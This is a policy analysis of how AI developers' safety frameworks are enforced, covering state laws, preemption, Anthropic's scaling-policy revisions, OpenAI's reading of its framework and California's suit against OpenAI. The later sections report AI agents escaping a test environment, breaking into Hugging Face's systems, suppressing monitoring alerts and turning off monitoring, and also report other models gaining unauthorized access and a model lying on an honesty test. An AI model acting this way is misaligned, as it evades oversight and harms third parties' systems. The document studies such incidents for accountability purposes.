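| State | CAISI, state attorneys general, New York's new office, the European Commission | Fines and court orders, or withdrawal of a model in the EU |
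| Industry | Companies' safety staff and boards, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers | An internal decision to delay a release |
| Third parties | Evaluators, auditors, campaign groups, journalists, customers and insurers | Bad publicity or lost business |

The industry side is the weakest. The Frontier Model Forum shares research and safety practices but has no system for penalizing members that break their frameworks. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can still improve behavior. He says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. The evidence for this is his own account, and he accepts that commercial competition can also lower standards.

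Third parties might do more if they had reliable information. An insurer could charge a higher premium to a developer with a poor audit, and a bank could refuse to buy from it. Neither needs a law to do so. But they can't judge how well a developer follows its framework until someone independent has checked, so the Illinois audits could strengthen the third side of the pyramid as much as the first.

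Gallagher favors a larger role for third parties and describes an idea from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Governments would set the results they want, and government-licensed private bodies would compete to develop methods for achieving them. She also points to American accounting, where a nonprofit board writes the standards and a federal agency oversees the board. Either arrangement would separate the people who write the rules from the companies that follow them. But a licensed body that depended on fees from developers would have a reason to be lenient, so the government would have to oversee these bodies too.

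### Missing steps

The American part of the pyramid has a wide gap between the civil penalty and the court order. For a serious breach of a framework, an attorney general can seek $1 million, a trivial sum for a large developer, or bring a broader case that may take years. The suit against OpenAI seeks a court order making the company change its practices and give up the profits from them, remedies that SB 53's penalty does not include. A fine set as a share of revenue would fill much of the gap.

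No state law lets officials stop a release while they investigate. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but the governor vetoed it in 2024, and CSIS found that newer bills omit this requirement. In June 2026 the federal government blocked foreign citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, but it did so through export controls, not as a penalty for breaking a framework. A power to pause a release for a few weeks would be less drastic than a recall and work like the stop orders described earlier.

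No official has to hear a developer's claim that a commitment is impractical, either. Under the state laws, the developer can change its framework and publish a justification, which officials can read but nobody has to accept or reject. The developer also faces no exit price of the kind discussed earlier. An office like New York's could at least review the justifications and ask for evidence.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, takes a more favorable view of the state approach. It argues that trusting companies to design their own practices, while giving the government the means to verify them, produces the evidence needed for better laws. It also says California must strengthen independent evaluation and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The argument is reasonable for a first law, but it assumes that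 the government will be able to verify companies' practices adequately before it needs the harsher sanctions.

Some officials and campaigners want those sanctions sooner. On 18 November California proposed safety and security standards, ongoing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, has proposed letting the government halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Neither proposal is law.

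### Federal preemption

Congress could also remove steps from the pyramid by preempting (overriding) state laws, but it had not done so by early December 2026. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement that would treat some state laws as preempted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC disputes that the president or the commission can preempt state law.

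The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, is the most important bill for safety frameworks. As drafted, it would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, all subjects that the laws in California, New York and Illinois cover. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline on 19 November of a version that would preserve state laws that are more protective. Her party will control both chambers from January 2027, which improves that version's chances, but its full text had not appeared by late November.

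The industry's case for a single national law is partly about cost. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argued at a panel that inconsistent state requirements burden small businesses most. That concern applies less to safety frameworks, because SB 53's framework duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and New York copied those duties. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

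If Congress sets a minimum and lets stronger state laws stand, somebody will have to decide which state laws are stronger. A state law with high fines and no audits is not clearly stronger or weaker than a federal law with audits and low fines, so a developer accused of breaking its framework would have good reason to litigate the question.

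## How departures by AI developers have been handled

AI developers began departing from their own safety commitments before any state could penalize them for it. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the consequences ranged from none, for finishing tests three days late, to a lawsuit, after one developer's agents attacked another company.

### Anthropic's late evaluations

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework that other developers soon imitated. The company promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities each time their effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold. It also promised to test every three months, because a model can improve after its main training, for example when developers give it new tools.

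In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reports a small number of shortfalls, and Anthropic (2026) lists four on the web page where it records changes to the policy.

| What the policy called for | What Anthropic did | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tests every three months | Finished the latest round three days late | The extra days produced better tests |
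| Certain placeholder tests of a model's ability to work alone | Used other tests without amending the policy | The new tests were better, and the policy was ambiguous about amendments |
| Tests that reveal what a model can do | Left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model | The risk of badly underestimating the models was low |
| Tests with a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale | Did not design the tests in one domain to establish the margin | Nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence |

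Anthropic could not keep its commitment to the margin with present means. It could have kept the three-month schedule, but it said that the schedule made teams favor frequent tests over thorough ones, in effect claiming that it was too burdensome for what it achieved. Anthropic had no such excuse for leaving out standard techniques, including asking the model to reason step by step and taking the best of several attempts. That omission looks like poor organization, and Anthropic responded suitably by starting to track such gaps.

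Anthropic's revised policy kept the fourfold trigger but extended the interval between tests from three months to six. A dangerous capability that appeared at a random moment would then wait an average of three months for the next test, instead of one and a half. Better tests could make up for the delay. For example, if each rushed test had a 60 per cent chance of finding the capability and each thorough test had a 90 per cent chance, rushed tests every three months would find it after about 3.5 months on average, and thorough tests every six months would find it after about 3.7. If the rushed tests' chance were below about 58 per cent, the thorough tests would find it sooner on average despite the longer interval. Anthropic published no such estimate, so outsiders had to trust that its tests would improve enough to offset the delay.

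Of the five criteria for telling an impractical commitment from an unwilling firm, Anthropic did best on disclosure. Hardly anyone outside the company could have known that its tests were three days late, so reporting the delay was good evidence of honesty. It announced the new schedule only after breaking the old one. It spent the extra days improving the tests, which suggests effort. It offered no comparison with OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and nobody independent judged whether the longer interval protected people as well as the original one.

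Outside criticism was mild. *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the new version weaker than the original. It argued that a firm promise to test at least every six months would have been better than the promise to test "routinely".

The theory supports tolerating the three-day delay, since it did little harm and Anthropic disclosed it. It also supports revising the safety margin. But the delay alone did not justify doubling the interval to six months, because a two-week grace period would have dealt with it. The case for six months depended entirely on the quality of the tests, and Anthropic could have strengthened that case by asking an outside evaluator to compare the two schedules.

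### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The October 2024 changes did not change Anthropic's main promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) stated that the company would not "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. If a model became too dangerous for the existing safeguards, Anthropic would have to improve them or stop.

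The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. In May 2025, Anthropic activated the third level, which it had designed for models that might help people with modest expertise make chemical or biological weapons. It had left the higher levels largely undefined, but staff generally expected them to include protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from state-backed thieves.

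Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general promise to stop. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The demanding safeguards for the most capable models are now mostly recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances that depend on its rivals.

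| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no rival will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed the rivals' safety, delaying if necessary |
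| Strong evidence shows that a rival has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic currently defines a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one year. None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay if a single careless rival is close behind, or if it cannot tell how careful its rivals are. Anthropic clarified in a later version that it can still choose to pause.

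The company justified the change by arguing that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its danger thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to build the highest safeguards. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

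Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, the co-founder Anthropic put in charge of the policy in October 2024, told *TIME* the company could not make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

### Karnofsky's defense

Holden Karnofsky led the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. He had worked with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, to develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says his own reason was mainly to correct design flaws, and that neither high current risk nor recent disappointment with governments prompted the change.

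He argues that a promise motivates a company only if its goal is ambitious but achievable. The third safety level required Anthropic to make its models robust against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help. Teams across the company had to cooperate, and he believes they would not have done so without the policy. The goal for the fourth level was so remote that staff preparing for it could either gamble on long shots or make ordinary improvements and hope for more time. Anthropic's leaders thought they might need to reach it within two years, and he saw no plausible way to do that without something like a pause.

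Karnofsky also says that the pledge put pressure on risk assessment. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down, so people had a strong incentive to conclude that it had not. He felt this pressure, but he does not think the company made any unreasonable judgments. A costly stop order puts the same pressure on risk assessment.

He thought a pause would have done little good because the evidence of danger would have been too weak to persuade anyone else. Nine months after activating the third level, and after helping to run a randomized trial, Anthropic still could not show whether the risk from biological weapons was low or high. A company that stopped then might look alarmist, and its rivals might find it easier to raise money and hire staff.

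Karnofsky thinks it would have been worse for Anthropic to wait until it needed to break the promise, because other developers would have learned that a commitment lasts only until it becomes inconvenient. The criteria for a genuine revision support him on timing, since a firm should change an emergency rule before it is triggered. Anthropic did not have much time left, however. Two weeks earlier, it had said that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required a written case about the risks and how the company had reduced them, not a pause. Anthropic published a report on those risks for Claude Opus 4.6, although it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold.

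### The charge of a broken promise

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic was right to be open about the change but still broke a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that people had relied on the earlier policies and that agreements between developers and governments will now be harder to reach. Gallagher cites the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

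Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, which also had an escape clause for competition. Under the old text, quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival had crossed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic also had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The new policy gives Anthropic a general freedom to lower its safeguards based on what rivals might do, even if Anthropic reaches a threshold first. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to stop.

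Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for making and breaking the promise. Mowshowitz agrees that a good reason for breaking a promise does not remove the consequences. Under an exit price, a firm can likewise be right to leave a commitment and still owe something for leaving.

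The claim that the commitment was impractical covers several different problems. Protecting model weights from the strongest states was not yet possible, and RAND's assessment is independent evidence of that. The thresholds were hard to verify. But the pledge was to build the safeguards or stop, and a company can always stop, just as a boat that has run out of quota can always stay in port. The main drawback of stopping was that rivals would continue.

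Judged by the five tests, Anthropic announced the change before departing from the old text, and it published its reasons and a record of the differences. It had spent heavily on the third safety level, but Karnofsky says its preparation for the fourth lacked urgency. Comparison with other firms is little help. Gallagher regards the pledge as the strongest any leading developer had made, so no other firm had shown that it could be kept. The substitute does not offer equal protection, and Anthropic does not claim that it does.

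### Roadmaps, risk reports and an archive

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is part of the substitute. It sets public goals for security, safeguards and related work. Anthropic describes these as targets on which it will openly grade itself, not as hard commitments. It says it will "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious simply because it cannot meet them.

Anthropic keeps its former goals in a public archive, so outsiders can check to some extent whether it has quietly made a goal easier. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records a goal on red-teaming, in which testers attack a company's own safeguards to find weaknesses. The company set the goal in February 2026 with a deadline of 1 January 2027, declared it complete on 6 October and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October. However, Anthropic itself decides whether it has met a goal.

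Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and the riskier ones that it uses only internally. If it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that rivals pose similar risks, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with a role in choosing the board, must both approve the report. These requirements act as conditions for using the competitor argument, although they are far less burdensome than a pause.

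The reports could be more candid than the old assessments, since admitting a danger no longer triggers a halt. External review would make them more reliable, but Anthropic requires it only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and will publish their views, including any criticism. Karnofsky concedes that the requirement should ideally start at a lower level of capability, but says that outside review was new and impartial reviewers were hard to find.

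Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was the fifth version in under five months. Some changes strengthened oversight. For example, version 3.2 let the trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, the kind of change an outside body should review.

Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to stop mainly drew criticism, and no regulator had to approve it. Under responsive regulation, it would make sense to revise commitments to safeguards that nobody can yet build, but not to drop the whole promise, because part of it was practical. Anthropic could have promised to halt for 30 days after crossing a high threshold while outsiders examined the evidence. Karnofsky would probably reply that he has little confidence that anyone can specify in advance when a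 unilateral pause would help. That is a good argument against an open-ended pause, but a short one has limited downsides and would give people time to settle the question.

### OpenAI's reading of its own framework

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026, was about what one of OpenAI's commitments meant. OpenAI classified the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, the first of its models to receive that rating. The Midas Project claimed that under OpenAI's own framework, the rating required safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

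Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, reports that OpenAI announced at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI responded to the criticism by calling the wording "ambiguous". It said it had meant the safeguards to apply only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was clear. This account of OpenAI's response comes from the company's critics, so it may omit part of its case.

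OpenAI claimed that the commitment did not cover the model, rather than that the safeguards were impractical. But outsiders cannot verify the commitment as OpenAI interprets it, because the safeguards would depend on an ability that the company cannot measure well. Under this interpretation, OpenAI could release one model after another without ever establishing that the condition for requiring the safeguards had been met.

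When nobody can measure the condition, the sensible default depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose the safeguards cost $10 million, and leaving them off a model that can work alone for long periods would cause $200 million of expected harm. The safeguards are then worth applying if the chance that the model has this ability is above 5 per cent. A developer that cannot measure the ability will struggle to be confident that the chance is lower.

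OpenAI does poorly on the test of asking first. It could have amended the wording before releasing the model, but instead defended its interpretation of it afterwards. It partly passes the disclosure test, since a careful reader of the safety report could find the problem. It applied some measures, but no independent body judged whether they were an adequate substitute.

The most useful comparison is with Anthropic, which in 2024 also found an ambiguity in its policy, about whether it could change its tests without an amendment. It counted the matter against itself and rewrote the text. Other developers have defended readings of their policies that suited them. xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week after publishing it, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent and argued that the limit did not apply to coding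 models.

The response was again public criticism. California's law against developers breaking their own frameworks had been in force for about a month, but to enforce it a prosecutor would first have had to persuade a court that the Midas Project's reading was correct.

Under the theory, an enforcer would want someone other than OpenAI to settle the meaning. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and applying the same principle here would give developers a reason to write clearly. OpenAI should then either apply the safeguards or openly amend the framework. If the ambiguity was genuine, a fine for the breach would be hard to justify. A penalty for misleading the public would require evidence that OpenAI knew its opening statement was wrong. Its admission on page 29 suggests that staff knew of the problem, but also that they did not hide it.

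### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) dates the subpoena to September, while IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) dates it to October. On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court.

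The suit rests on two general laws. The first, California's Unfair Competition Law, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI, besides making misleading statements about safety, let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state says OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while missing or ignoring signs that agents were escaping. The second is public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger of unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

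IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure comes from the company's own reports and is not a count of confirmed attacks. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cited an October announcement by OpenAI that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring.

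OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, objected that the state had singled the company out over a problem common to every major lab. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that act against its instructions, and he promised to keep working with the attorney general. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

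Neither ground depends on whether OpenAI's promises were practical, and the company's public answer does not claim that they were impossible to keep. But its statement that every lab has the problem comes close to that claim, and OpenAI may develop the argument in court. The argument has some support, since Anthropic reported on 30 July that its own models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. However, bad habits across an industry can also cause a common failure, as with the nursing homes in Nevada that restrained most of their residents.

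OpenAI gets limited support from the other tests. According to the state, OpenAI reassured the public when it should have given warning. Its disclosure of the attack is weak evidence of good faith, because a company whose systems have been broken into will probably notice. OpenAI has invested in more isolated test environments since July, which suggests that at least some better protection was available earlier, although the need for it is easier to see in hindsight. It could also have postponed testing its most capable models until the environment was secure, which would have been a safe substitute for a promise it could not yet keep.

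Besides the court orders and the surrender of profits mentioned earlier, Bonta wants OpenAI to return money or property gained through unfair competition. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI would have to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments. The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each of OpenAI's two named entities would owe $200,000. If it counted one violation for each of a million customers misled by a false statement, each entity would owe $2.5 billion.

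No court has ruled that OpenAI broke the law or created a public nuisance, and applying nuisance law to the testing of AI models is new.

Bonta's actions followed an enforcement pyramid, escalating from an investigation to a subpoena and then to a suit. Under the theory, quick escalation would be justified when the next failure could be much worse. The orders to secure testing would also take priority over monetary relief, because they protect people whether or not OpenAI was to blame. Any deception deserves a separate penalty, even if secure testing proves harder than anyone expected.

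His language could set off the compliance trap Parker described. He called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety, and OpenAI already says the state is treating it unfairly. California also has a large financial stake in the companies it regulates. The L.A. Times reports that AI-related venture investment in the state reached $366 billion in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. That stake could have made a threat to sue hard to believe, so suing probably made the state's other threats more credible.

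### Promises that rivals do not share

OpenAI and Anthropic both cited what other companies do, OpenAI when it complained that the state had singled it out and Anthropic when it explained why it dropped its pledge. Anthropic's argument is more developed, and it is the hardest claim that a commitment is impractical for an enforcer to judge.

As with the fishing boats, much depends on whether one company's restraint would reduce the danger. It might not for some risks. If four developers offer equally helpful models to someone who wants to build a weapon, and one withdraws its model, that person can use another. Restraint matters more for accidents that a company's own systems cause. If each of four developers has an independent 2 per cent chance a year of causing a disaster, the yearly chance of at least one disaster is about 7.8 per cent. If one developer stops, the chance falls to about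 5.9 per cent, so stopping removes nearly all the risk that developer had added.

Anthropic replies that its rivals would not behave the same if it paused. If its absence made the other three less careful, and each one's chance of disaster rose from 2 to about 2.7 per cent, the total risk would be the same as before the pause. Nobody knows whether a pause would have that effect. The reply is plausible if a pause ends the leading safety research or gives investors a reason to back a careless firm, and less plausible if the pause is dramatic enough to frighten governments into acting. Karnofsky expects the first result in the current political climate but says the second could become more likely.

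He also disputes that developers face a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see any pause as an opportunity. If he is right, a pledge between rivals would fail because those companies would refuse to sign or would sign and cheat, and only an outside authority could bind them.

Another argument for revising the pledge is that a company should replace a strong promise it expects to break with a weaker one it can make honestly. Karnofsky doubts that any leading developer would make a significant pause on its own because of such a policy. If he is right, the old text gave the public false comfort, and the new one will show lawmakers who read it that voluntary promises cannot keep the risks low.

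On the other hand, Anthropic knew it had rivals when it made the promise, and the escape clause shows it had thought about them. People may have chosen to work there, or argued for lighter regulation, partly because of a pledge that was supposed to hold under pressure. Anthropic is also one of a few leading developers, unlike a single boat in a crowded fishery.

Anthropic's departure may also influence other developers. If Amodei is right that rivals match Anthropic's responsible practices, they may also notice when it relaxes a commitment. Karnofsky hopes they will instead copy its risk reports and roadmaps, but he admits that the policy's text does not ensure those documents will be good.

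Anthropic has a strong case for release from the parts of its old pledge that require safeguards it could build only with a government's help. Its case is moderate on misuse, where attackers can turn to other models. It is weakest on risks that arise inside the company, such as agents escaping from tests, because a rival's carelessness does not make those harder to prevent. An enforcer could grant release in the first case, ask for evidence in the second and refuse release in the third.

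### Binding every developer

Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties with authority over all leading developers decide whether each developer's case for safety is adequate. It also recommends that countries use similar standards of evidence, so that developers do not benefit from the weakest standards.

Amodei's November 2026 essay outlines five elements of a law. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to testing and auditing, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and pace the most advanced development more generally. The last two address the competitor argument most directly. A company that assesses its risks honestly and holds back can still lose ground to one that assesses them just as honestly and goes ahead anyway, but a common speed limit stops both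 from gaining by rushing.

He considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He writes that the company has taken unilateral steps towards the five principles and hopes to formalize them. Until it formalizes those steps, it can presumably reverse them, as it reversed the pledge.

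A leading company that asks for a speed limit may also be protecting its lead. Karnofsky replies that an offer of a draw is most credible when it comes from the leader, since a losing company would be expected to want one. Lawmakers can allow for both motives by having someone other than the leading companies set the limit. An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei wants the United States to seek safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls, but such coordination would take time and be hard to verify.

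In the meantime, a developer can make a promise that takes effect when its rivals accept the same one. Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors is similar, but it applies only when there is strong evidence that all its competitors are careful, and Karnofsky says a company can rarely know this about its rivals. Evaluators embedded at every leading developer could supply the evidence. If they reported to a common body, that body could announce when the condition had been met, and Anthropic would no longer judge whether its own promise applied.
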